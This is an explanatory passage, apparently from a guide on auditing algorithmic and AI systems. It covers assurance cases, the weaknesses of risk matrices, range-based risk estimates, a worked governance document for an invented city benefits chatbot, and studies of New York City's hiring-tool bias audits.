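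Of the four links, the triggering condition, the fault and the missed detection belong under cause in this form, and the harm belongs under effect. An auditor who writes only one sentence under cause will probably describe the fault and leave out why nobody caught it.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* starts from a claim that the system is acceptable and gives the reasons to believe it. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), requires the argument to include its evidence and explicit assumptions. Engineers have long written such cases, which they call safety cases, for aircraft and nuclear plants. Lee and colleagues divide them into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two.

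Someone defending the Barcelona service could have claimed that it treats men and women equally. The evidence would be that women made up about half of both the registered candidates and the people hired. The argument would be that similar shares at registration and hiring mean equal treatment in between. Writing that argument down lets a reader object that overall totals may hide a gap in one kind of job.

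Engineers call such an objection a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The paper reviews 46 papers and concludes that teams record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasoning behind them. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records what the objection is, who raised it and when, why it matters, which part of the system it affects, and how the team responded, including any remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question.

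Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep the objections they rejected, so that a later auditor can see why they were rejected. This is sensible, because a reasonable rejection may stop being reasonable after the supplier changes the model. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two example systems and have not yet studied how other people use them, so nobody knows whether the cards lead to better decisions.

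A written argument can still be weak. Lee and colleagues give an example which argues that a new language model is safe and acceptable because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This follows only if those models are safe for the same use and the benchmarks cover the harms that matter there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning depends on how well the tests represent real conditions. A team writing an assurance case also starts with the conclusion it hopes to reach, so it may look less hard for contrary evidence.

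A finding describes what is wrong, who it affects and what might be done about it, but usually includes little about the parts of the system that produced no findings. An assurance case sets out why the team thinks the whole system is acceptable, so readers can challenge any step, though they may have to work through a long argument to find out who could get hurt. Findings are probably enough for a small operator with a list of known problems, but a hospital that wants to rely on a new diagnostic model should ask for the assurance case as well.

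### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

An operator with 30 findings also has to decide which to deal with first. Lam and colleagues distinguish an audit, which reaches a verdict such as pass or fail, from a risk assessment, which produces an open-ended list of risks in order of priority. Most risk assessments rank risks by *severity* (how bad the harm would be) and *likelihood* (how often to expect it).

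A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each divided into a few bands such as low, medium and high. The cell where the two bands meet gives the rating, usually shown as a traffic-light colour. A team can complete a matrix in an afternoon, and a director can read it at a glance.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrix ratings can be badly wrong. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it can give very different risks the same rating. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

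Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would get the highest frequency rating, but the single spill would rate as more severe and so as the higher risk. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. (The example assumes that only the total matters. Ten pounds of fuel at once might do more damage than the same amount in drips.)

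Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. In a simple example, severity and frequency are scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. The true risk is severity times frequency.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
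| A | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.30 (low) | 0.45 (low) | Low | 0.135 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B is about twice the risk. It gets every pair of a medium and a low hazard in this example the wrong way round, because all the medium hazards have a true risk below 0.125 and all the low ones have at least that. A manager who used the matrix to choose the greater risk from such a pair would always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time.

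This pattern is common in practice, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for it in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry. The more severe infections were rarer, and the largest risk in the "low" band was 1,000 times the smallest. But the matrix ranked the bands correctly for the real infections, and it failed only when they added hypothetical ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

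Their "true" risks also depended partly on judgement. They counted an HIV infection as 1,000 times as bad as an Epstein-Barr infection, but Epstein-Barr still came out as 900 times the risk of HIV because it is so common. Few blood banks would set their priorities that way, so a calculated figure can mislead as easily as a coloured cell.

### Estimating numbers with ranges

Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of real quantities, such as people affected per year, with a range for each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) address the usual objection, that nobody has the data, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that assessors can still use broad bands, such as powers of ten, if they break the scenario into steps and record the evidence and assumptions behind each. They focus mainly on catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI, but the method suits smaller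 systems better because more of the steps leave records.

The four links supply the steps. Say the benefits office decides 20,000 cases a year:

- Between 5% and 10% of claimants have an income that changes weekly.
- For 1% to 4% of those claimants, the model wrongly recommends stopping the payment.
- When an experienced caseworker repeated some old reviews, the original reviewers turned out to have caught three of 12 wrong recommendations. With so few cases, the share they miss could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

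Lowest estimate: 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.47 ≈ 5 people a year

Highest estimate: 20,000 × 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.91 ≈ 73 people a year

The values are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest together, so a computer simulation that draws repeatedly from each range, as Krisper recommends, would usually give a narrower result. The rough version still gives the office an estimate of how many people are affected, which it can debate, and shows where more evidence would help most. The model's error rate has the widest range, with its highest value four times its lowest, so the auditor should test more claimants with changing incomes.

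Numerical ratings help only if readers can see how they were reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company for not making clear how it rates each hazard's likelihood, severity and observability, which it multiplies to give a score from 1 to 64. A score of 48 on that scale looks precise but has the same fault as FMEA's risk priority number.

### Harms that do not share a scale

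Some harms are hard to measure on a common scale. A benefits office could stop someone's rent money, leak their medical history or humiliate them in an interview, and no numerical weighting of these harms would satisfy everyone. *AI Harmonics* (2025) therefore proposes ranked categories such as minor, moderate and severe. People who judge harms then only have to agree on their order, not on how many times worse one is than another, though even agreeing on the order can be difficult when they have different perspectives.

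Likelihood may also have to be a judgement. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rates the ways AI benchmarks can mislead their users, and its assessors choose likelihood scores based on the available evidence and their professional experience. This is reasonable for a new system with no record of failures, but an auditor who does the same should state that the rating is an opinion and say who holds it.

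Risks rated in ranked categories cannot be added up. ISO acknowledges, in a list of the limitations of risk matrices quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. A fault that causes minor harm to 50,000 people can therefore stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

In most audits, it is better to describe severity in words, estimate the number of people affected where records allow, and keep the two in separate columns, with the strength of the evidence beside them. If the system's design is the only evidence for a severe harm, the auditor should test for that harm and not lower its severity because the evidence is thin.

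### Residual risk

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, so its rating depends heavily on how effective the auditor judges them to be. The benefits office's model makes between 10 and 80 wrong recommendations a year about people with changing incomes. If the auditor assumes, based on the written procedure, that caseworkers catch 90% of these, between one and eight a year go uncaught. The repeated reviews suggest a much higher range, 5 to 73, which the auditor should use because it is based on what caseworkers actually did.

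Adding a second reviewer may help less than the office expects. If each reviewer misses a random half of the errors, together they will miss a quarter. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's approval, or both rely on the same misleading score, they will tend to miss the same errors.

Organisations often compare residual risk with a limit they have set. Lee and colleagues describe a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 and an approved limit of 0.25, which makes it acceptable. But if the true score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, the decision is much less clear, and the people who approve the system should know that.

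An overall figure can also hide who bears the risk. Seventy-three people are less than 0.4% of the office's 20,000 cases, but they could be as much as 3.6% of the claimants with changing incomes.

### Why "not tested" is not "low risk"

Risk registers often have no way to show that nobody checked a risk, so readers take a blank or green cell to mean that the risk is low. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* require auditors to report significant limits on their work, including any refusal of access to records or people. If readers might assume that an audit covered more than it did, the auditors should also state what was outside its scope.

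A register can follow the same rule with three separate entries:

| Entry | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Low risk | The auditor examined the failure, and even the top of the estimated range is tolerable |
| Inconclusive | The auditor examined it, but the range includes both tolerable and intolerable results |
| Not tested | The auditor has no direct evidence, and the entry gives the reason |

Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, so a brief test for a severe failure belongs under "inconclusive" even if it finds none. In the Barcelona audit, privacy belongs under "not tested" because the funding did not cover it.

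Counting untested failures as low risk also gives operators a reason to withhold their logs, because a company that does so will look safer in the register than one that hands them over. The auditor can still rate the severity of an untested failure, since that does not depend on how often it happens, and should record what a test would require. For the missing candidates over 55 in Barcelona, that would be the original registration data and a log of the analysts' searches.

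## The governance document, with a worked example

After an audit, the organisation that runs the system has to decide what to repair, what to tolerate and when to stop using it. The *governance document* records those decisions and the evidence behind them, and a senior official signs it. Several public templates partly overlap with it, including the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools, and the assessment form that the Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) explains to federal staff.

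The document has eleven parts, and each should help somebody make a decision.

| Part | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| The system and its permitted uses | Whether to allow a proposed use |
| Audit scope, access and exclusions | How far to rely on the audit |
| Affected people | Whose results to check separately |
| Register of failure modes | What to repair first |
| Safeguards and their owners | Who must act, and with what budget |
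| Thresholds | When to restrict or stop the system |
| Monitoring | Whether the system has crossed a threshold |
| Events that trigger a new audit | When to stop relying on the old results |
| Accepted residual risks | Whether to run the system despite what remains |
| Complaints and appeals | How to put things right for one person |
| Public summary | Whether a member of the public should rely on the system |

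Suppose a city runs an online assistant that answers questions about food, rent and childcare benefits. A search program finds passages in a store of official pages in English and Spanish, and a language model from an outside supplier uses them to write an answer with links. Residents have about 10,000 conversations a month with it in English and 2,000 in Spanish. Every figure about the city is invented.

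### The system, the audit and the people affected

The city allows the assistant to explain published rules and point people to forms. It may not tell anyone whether they qualify, and caseworkers may not use it to decide claims. Without that last rule, a busy caseworker might start pasting the assistant's answers into decision letters, a use that nobody has audited.

A weak version of this part describes the technology at length but leaves the uses vague, or goes out of date. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the published record of a British government assistant with the same basic design, gives the exact version of the language model, which an auditor would need. But the record was published in October 2025 and describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The team began opening the assistant to everyone with the GOV.UK app in May 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK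 Chat* (2026). A copy of the record from June still described the test, so anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how many people a wrong answer could reach.

For the part about the audit itself, *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends reporting the auditors' background, the scope, their access, time and funding, who chose and paid them, any independent review, and what would make the results obsolete. In the example, the city's audit office hired an outside firm for six weeks. The auditors read 600 recorded conversations and could rerun them with different pages. They had only black-box access to the model, and the supplier refused to show them its records. They did not examine voice input.

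This part also has to explain how the auditors chose their cases. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency's chat services, found that 24 of 40 staff had handled several conversations at once, which risks sending one taxpayer's details to another. The auditors had picked the 40 from staff whose records already suggested they did this, and they warn that the result does not apply to the whole workforce. Without that warning, a manager might conclude that 60% of all chat staff handle several conversations at once.

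Under "affected people", the city lists Spanish speakers, people who read with difficulty, first-time applicants, and children whose parents rely on the answers. A weak document would list only "all residents". Naming a group gives the auditors a reason to sample it separately. If they had drawn 600 conversations from the whole month, only about 100 would have been in Spanish, too few to learn much from. The tax agency's chatbot, which gives preprogrammed answers and does not use generative AI, had a more obvious fault that affected Spanish speakers. TIGTA found that they could not type a question into a search box, although English speakers could.

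### One failure mode in full

Reviewers who know the benefit rules and read both languages checked 300 randomly chosen conversations in each language. They compared every answer with the rules in force on the day of the conversation.

| Invented results | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 300 conversations | 9 | 2 |
| Observed rate | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 1.6–5.6% | 0.2–2.4% |
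| Wrong answers a month, at that interval | About 30–110 | About 20–240 |

If the error rate were the same in both languages, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the sample alone is not enough to show whether Spanish speakers get worse answers. English speakers may receive just as many wrong answers in total, because they use the assistant five times as often. The English errors therefore need their own entry in the register.

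The auditors suspected that the city updates its Spanish pages late, and the publishing log supported this. When a rule changed, staff usually corrected the English page the same day and the Spanish page about 12 days later.

To test the suspicion, the auditors first reran each of the nine conversations three times unchanged and got the wrong answer every time. They then swapped in the current Spanish pages, keeping the question, instructions and model the same, and eight of the nine answers were right. Without those eight errors, one Spanish answer in 300 would have been wrong, compared with two in English, so outdated pages could explain the whole gap.

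The auditors can now grade each link in the chain on the scale of support:

| Link | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A rule changes, and the Spanish page stays out of date for days | Observed in operation |
| Fault | The assistant answers a Spanish question from the old page | Observed in operation and reproduced in a test |
| Missed detection | The user follows the link to check and finds the same old rule | Suggested by the design |
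| Harm | Someone misses a deadline or does not apply | Not tested |

The usual safeguards would do little about this failure. GOV.UK Chat, for example, links each answer to its source pages and reminds users to check them. That helps when an answer misstates its source page, but not when the page itself is wrong. The Government Digital Service also measures "groundedness", meaning how strictly an answer follows the pages the search retrieved. The city's eight wrong answers would probably score well on that measure, because they repeat an official page.

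The finding, in the four parts that US government auditors use, could read:

> City policy requires answers in every language to match the rules in force, with no more than 1% wrong. Reviewers found nine wrong answers in 300 Spanish conversations. The main cause is probably that the assistant uses Spanish pages staff have not yet updated. About 30 to 110 Spanish conversations a month may contain a wrong answer, and nobody knows how many people have lost money as a result.

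The director of benefits set the 1% limit before the audit, because the city's phone staff get about 1% of similar questions wrong. Even the bottom of the Spanish range, 1.6%, is above the limit, so the finding does not depend on the comparison with English. The English range includes 1%, so the English entry is "inconclusive".

The auditors rate the severity as serious because six of the nine answers gave an old deadline or income limit, which could cost a household a month's payment. They place the finding near the top of the register because of this severity, because it could affect dozens of households a month, and because they have reproduced its cause.

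### The fix and its owner

Correcting the nine answers one by one would achieve very little, because the next rule change would produce new errors. The Government Digital Service similarly rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because its assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages.

The city chooses two measures. From now on, the assistant may use a Spanish page only if it matches the latest English version. Otherwise, it tells the user that it has no current answer and gives the number of a Spanish-language phone line. Within three months, the city will also start publishing rule changes in both languages on the same day.

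Each Spanish page has to carry the version number of the English page it translates. The page's date is not enough for the matching rule, because someone could correct a typo, which would update the date, and leave last year's income limit in place.

The city could instead let the model write Spanish answers from English pages. This would avoid the delay, but the model would translate legal terms by itself, and nobody has tested how well it does that.

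The engineering lead owns the matching rule. The head of benefits publishing owns the publishing change, because that person sets the translators' deadlines. A weak document would make the assistant's product manager, who cannot make a translator in another department work faster, responsible for both. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* recommends naming a senior owner who is accountable for how staff use a tool, not just for its technical delivery. NIST's Playbook, a companion to its risk framework, suggests documenting whether the people who receive concerns have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" the system.

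The document should name each owner by job title, so that it stays correct when someone leaves. A separate contact list can show who holds each job. The *AI use case impact assessment* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires agencies to update their internal register when the accountable owner changes.

### When to restrict or stop the assistant

Mayor Eric Adams kept New York's business chatbot online after reporters found that it was giving unlawful advice, though he conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" (Associated Press, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). Nearly two years later, The Markup reports, the next mayor presented closing it as one of several ways to save money. A threshold agreed in advance would have given both mayors a firmer basis for deciding whether to shut it down.

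A useful threshold has a measure, a number and a consequence. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* includes an example in which a fictional council uses software to allocate school places. If the software scores 0.85 or less on a measure of equal treatment by sex or religion, the council reconfigures the model. This is much better than a promise to "monitor fairness", although the example does not cover what happens to that year's school places while the model is being reconfigured.

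People can also disagree about which cases a number applies to. The New York City Comptroller found that the chat feature on the city's website took more than 24 seconds to load in the responsible agency's own tests. City policy allowed an average of three seconds for simple transactions, but the agency replied that these were complex transactions, with a limit of 30 seconds. To avoid a similar argument, the benefits document defines a wrong answer as one that conflicts with the rules in force or omits a condition that would change what the person should do. Reviewers count every such answer as wrong, whatever caused it.

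Each month, reviewers will check 300 random Spanish conversations. The number of errors that should trigger action depends on how often the city is willing to act on a false alarm:

| True error rate | Chance of six or more errors in 300 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, as the replays suggest is possible | Less than 0.1% |
| 1%, the city's limit | 8% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 3%, the rate in the audit | 89% |

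Six is the lowest number that an assistant exactly at the limit would reach less than one month in ten. The table also shows that the rule would miss an assistant with twice the permitted error rate in almost half of all months. The city would need larger samples to catch it sooner.

If a sample contains six or more errors, the matching rule takes effect and the assistant stops using outdated Spanish pages. If a later sample still contains six or more, the city switches off written answers in Spanish and shows people a list of official pages and the phone number. The city restores the answers only after the assistant makes no more than two errors on 300 recorded questions. An assistant with a 3% error rate would pass that test less than 1% of the time.

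The nine errors found in the audit cross the first threshold, so the rule for that threshold has to take effect immediately. A product team that saw the results before suggesting a threshold could avoid this by suggesting ten.

Switching off the Spanish answers would also do harm, since about 97% of them are right and the alternative may be a long wait on the phone. The city therefore restricts the pages first and closes the service only if that fails.

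### Monitoring

The reviewers must compare each answer with the current rules, because if they used the Spanish page, they would mark most of the nine errors as correct. Checking 300 conversations in each language takes 50 hours a month at five minutes per conversation, and the document has to state whose budget pays for those hours.

The city must also track how often the assistant refers Spanish speakers to the phone line. The matching rule would have turned the eight wrong answers into referrals rather than correct answers. If a fifth of Spanish questions end in a referral and nobody answers the phone, the error rate will look very good even though Spanish speakers get less help than before.

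Somebody also has to check the monitoring data. The tax agency's reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although managers told TIGTA the system allowed only three. One possible cause was that staff did not close finished chats. Managers used these reports to follow changes in the service but had no performance measures and did not verify the figures. In the city, the head of monitoring recounts 20 conversations a month from the original records, which should be enough to catch an error that large.

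### What the data leave uncertain

Five of the nine wrong answers came from a single outdated page about childcare, so the errors are not fully independent. The true range is therefore wider than 1.6–5.6%, and its lower end might not be above the 1% limit. The auditors also took their sample from January, when the city changes many income limits. In a month with fewer changes, outdated pages might cause far fewer errors.

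The replays show that current pages correct these particular answers. With only nine cases, though, late pages could account for between 57% and 98% of Spanish errors. Nobody has explained the ninth error or replayed the two English ones. The matching rule has not yet run on live questions, so the repair has not reached the highest level of support, "confirmed by a fix".

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the wrong answers harmed anyone. Some people may have ignored a wrong answer, phoned the city or asked a neighbour. To find out, the city could contact people who received one of the six serious wrong answers, if it has their permission and their details, or look for late claims that followed a Spanish conversation. The document gives the benefits department two months to try to find out.

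### Two shorter entries

The register also includes failures with much weaker evidence.

| Invented entry | The assistant leaves out an exception | The supplier keeps what people type |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mechanism | The general rule and its exceptions are on different pages, and the search finds only the first, so someone who qualifies does not apply | People mention illnesses or debts, the supplier stores their messages, and the details leak |
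| Evidence | A diagram of the search shows no step that looks for exceptions | None. The contract forbids storage, but the supplier refused access to its records |
| Support | Suggested by the design | Not tested |
| Severity | Serious | Serious |
| Likelihood | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguard for now | A link to the exceptions page on answers about the 12 rules known to have exceptions | A filter that blocks card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses |
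| Owner | Engineering lead | Head of purchasing |
| Next step | Test 300 questions that involve an exception within six weeks | Obtain the storage records or an independent auditor's report within 60 days |

Australia's assessment form could hide failures like these. DTA's *Human-centred values* tells staff to fill the final risk table with any risks they rated medium or high before considering safeguards. If staff rate an untested risk low for lack of evidence, it won't appear in the table that senior officials are most likely to read.

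The filter in the right-hand column is a partial safeguard at best. GOV.UK Chat uses a similar one, which rejects questions containing common patterns such as an email address or a credit card number. A filter of this kind detects only data with a recognisable format, so it would let through "I lost my job after my cancer treatment".

### New audits and accepted risks

The city requires a retest for a reworded instruction or a new version of the model. It requires a new audit for a new language, a new benefit programme, a connection to claim forms or use by caseworkers, because the old audit did not examine the people or decisions involved. The city also commissions a new audit if it has to switch off the Spanish answers, and in any case after 12 months.

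A weak version gives only a date, or exempts a system from scrutiny because it is called temporary. The US tax agency ran its live chat as a "pilot" from November 2017 to June 2025. Managers told TIGTA that this was why they did not formally assess the staff's performance on it, although no agency-wide policy prevented them. The agency then made the service permanent without assessing how well it worked. New York's chatbot was still in "beta testing" two years after its launch, and the Comptroller's auditors learned that there were no plans to change that. Under the benefits document, any large increase in users is therefore a reason for a new audit, whatever the city calls the service.

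When an official accepts a risk, the document should state what they knew, what they accepted and when the acceptance ends. In the example, the director of benefits accepts that up to 1.9% of Spanish answers may still be wrong, which is the top of the range if one error in 300 remains. This acceptance ends after three months, when the city will have three new samples. The director also accepts the inconclusive English result until reviewers have checked 1,000 more conversations.

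The director does not accept the untested risk that the supplier stores messages. If the head of purchasing cannot get the evidence within 60 days, the city will start looking for another supplier. A weak document has only a single signature at the end, so readers cannot tell whether the official accepted this risk or never noticed it.

### Complaints and appeals

According to the appeals field in GOV.UK Chat's record, the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. The answer is accurate, and the form allows it. But someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong summary loses as much as someone whose claim a caseworker wrongly rejects.

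The city therefore lets anyone report a wrong answer with a button, and a named team must read the report within three working days. Anyone who lost money after following an answer can also ask the benefits office to review the case, and the office will treat a late claim as on time where the law allows. Each conversation has a reference number, so the claimant does not have to prove what the assistant told them. The city keeps each conversation at least until the deadline to appeal has passed.

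The document should name who reads the reports. The tax agency's chatbot asked users two questions about whether it had helped, then told them the agency was collecting their answers to improve the service. When TIGTA requested the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

These routes should stay open after the assistant is shut down, because a parent who got a wrong answer in March may not discover the resulting loss until June. NIST's Playbook recommends deciding in advance which records of a retired system to keep and for how long, partly because investigators may need them.

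### The public summary

Lam and colleagues report that the outcomes and methods of most algorithm audits go unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The UK standard favours publishing a record with some fields blacked out over publishing nothing. It divides the record into a short first tier for the general public and a detailed second tier for journalists, campaigners and other specialists.

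The first tier covers what the tool does and why the public body uses it. It has no field for known faults, so a reader could finish it without learning when to be careful. The city's summary includes them:

> The benefits assistant explains the city's rules in English and Spanish. It cannot tell you whether you qualify. When we checked 300 Spanish conversations, nine answers were wrong, mostly because our Spanish pages were out of date. The assistant now gives you a phone number if it does not have a current page. If a wrong answer made you miss a deadline, you can call us and we will review your case.

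The city has to publish the Spanish version of this summary on the same day as the English one.

### Who approves the document

Different people should write and approve the document. DTA requires each assessment to have an assessing officer and an approving officer, and Australian policy adds an accountable owner for each use of AI. According to ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for computing, high-risk uses also need an annual review and oversight by a designated board or senior executive, and agencies must report the remaining risks to DTA.

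In the city, the auditors sign the findings, and each owner signs for the safeguards they have agreed to run. The director of benefits then approves the whole document, because the director can switch the assistant off and runs the department that has to deal with people who lose payments. The head of technology would be a worse choice, since the technology department gets the credit when residents use the assistant and does not see the late claims.

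The auditors do not approve the document, because they would then be judging their own decision at the next audit. In a small organisation one person may have to do several of these jobs, but a second person can usually still read and sign the document.

The UK government estimates that a team needs three to five hours to complete its transparency record after gathering the information. A full governance document would take much longer, mainly because people have to agree on the thresholds and owners.

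### When the auditors and the product team disagree

The Comptroller's audit of New York's website and chatbot has a good format for recording disputes. The report prints the agency's response, followed by the auditors' comment on it, under nearly every recommendation, and the agency's full reply at the end. The agency disagreed with all seven recommendations. For instance, the auditors wanted structured tests designed to make the chatbot fail. The agency answered that it already did such testing, and the auditors commented that it had supplied only a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

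The format lets readers judge the arguments but does not resolve the dispute. For each disagreement, the city adds one line on what evidence would settle it and another on what happens until then.

Suppose the product team objects that the Spanish reviewers were stricter than the English ones. Two new reviewers can test this by each marking the same 100 conversations, with Spanish and English mixed and the earlier marks hidden. Until they finish, the matching rule stays in force, because an unnecessary phone call does less harm than a missed payment.

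The team also objects that the assistant repeated official pages correctly, so the translators are responsible for the errors. The auditors reply that the pages are part of the system and that residents were misinformed either way. Both sides agree on what happened, so more evidence would not settle the dispute, and the director has to decide. The director sides with the auditors and records the reason, but moves the repair budget from the product team to the publishing department.

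Agreement can hide problems too. The tax agency agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. One was to correct a programming error that distorted the figures for how long chats lasted. The agency replied that it would work with its supplier to find the cause, determine what was needed and then make a recommendation. It could take years to do this without breaking any promise. In the city's document, a response counts as agreement only if it includes an action, a date and the evidence that will show the action is complete.

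### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the supplier announces that it will withdraw the current model in 60 days. The city runs the old and new versions on the same 600 recorded questions, without showing the new answers to residents. In English, each version gets two answers wrong, but the new version has corrected both old errors and introduced two new ones. The reviewers would miss this change if they compared only the totals, so they read every pair of answers that differ in substance.

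The mechanisms in the register show which entries to reopen. An entry containing only "the assistant may be inaccurate" would not show what to retest. Outdated pages would mislead any model, so that entry needs only a brief check that the matching rule still works. The missing exceptions depend partly on how the model uses the passages it receives, so the engineers repeat that test in full. The head of purchasing checks whether the contract's ban on storing messages covers the new version.

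This procedure only works if the city knows about the update. The contract should let the city choose an exact version and require the supplier to give notice before any change and keep the old version available while the city tests the new one. If the supplier will not agree, the city can send the system the same 50 questions every day and investigate when the answers change more than usual. That would reveal a large change but could easily miss a rare new error.

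The document also needs upkeep. Raji and colleagues took SMACTR's design history file from the medical device industry, where makers must update the file's risk analysis whenever they discover a new risk. GAO recommended that the US tax agency introduce quality checks on the entries in its list of AI systems. The city can check its own document with little effort by having someone outside the product team compare it with the running system once a quarter, starting with the model's version number, the owners and the date of the last sample.

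The city keeps every earlier version of the document, with the date of each change and the name of whoever approved it. If a claimant appeals over an answer from March, the benefits office can look up which model was running, which pages it could use and which faults the city knew about at the time.

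## Studies of whether audits work in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusually easy to study because employers have to publish the results of their bias audits. Researchers have counted and read the published audits and interviewed auditors, and the state comptroller has examined how the city enforces the law. These studies show how audits work as a legal requirement, but not whether they improve products. The best-known evidence on that comes from audits of software that analyses photographs of faces.

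### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 391 employers' websites in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. After an hour's training, 155 Cornell University students searched the sites as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked for an audit report and for the notice that tells candidates about the hiring tool. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers publishing both.

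A missing report is a violation only if the employer uses a tool that the law covers, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. The missing reports therefore don't show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, but only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision.

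Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for it. Some are innocent, since the employer may not use such a tool or may send its notices by email, but others are not, such as having an audit and hiding the results. The 18 reports would mean a compliance rate of 90% if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, and 9% if it covered 200. Both rates assume that every employer with a report needed one, but one employer published its report with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool.

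The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

The 5% figure is also a poor estimate for the whole city, because the sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the rate.

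Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, the warning level in US employment guidelines. (The paper also says 96% were above 0.80, but nine out of 386 would make it about 98%.) However, auditors in a related study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began searching.

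Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor audit results. The theoretical maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers with the worst results therefore gain the most from not publishing, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

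### What the published reports leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, as some reports dealt with several tools or jobs. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on these issues, but the team has published its data and code so that others can check its work.

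| Missing information | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| The date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| The race or sex of some candidates | 83% |
| The job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |
| The auditor's name | 3% |

The missing data on race and sex matter most, because some audits had more candidates of unknown race or sex than known. To see how much this could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues took each group in turn and assumed that all the unknown candidates belonged to it and that the tool had rejected them all. Under that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.80. When they instead assumed that the unknown candidates had the same mix of groups as the known candidates, the figure was 28%. Readers cannot tell from the published reports which figure is closer to the truth.

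In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real candidates. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. The calculations in such an audit can be correct without providing any information about the hiring tool.

Real records used in an audit may also come from other employers, because the law lets employers that use the same software pool their data. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published results from some of the same analyses. But employers set their own pass marks, which can change the ratios. A candidate reading a pooled report usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer they are applying to.

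In this larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is much higher than the nine in 386 (2.3%) that Wright and colleagues found, partly because theirs is a share of individual ratios rather than of audits. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios, for different races, sexes and combinations of the two. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, independently of the others, about 38% of audits would contain at least one. The rest of the difference may come from the later audits or from chance.

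The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 they had from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Others had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the old one could no longer compare the two years.

### What the auditors said

Some of these problems begin when auditors try to get data, before they calculate anything. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024), and many described this difficulty. The law places duties on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the records. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them, and others found that confidentiality agreements made access difficult.

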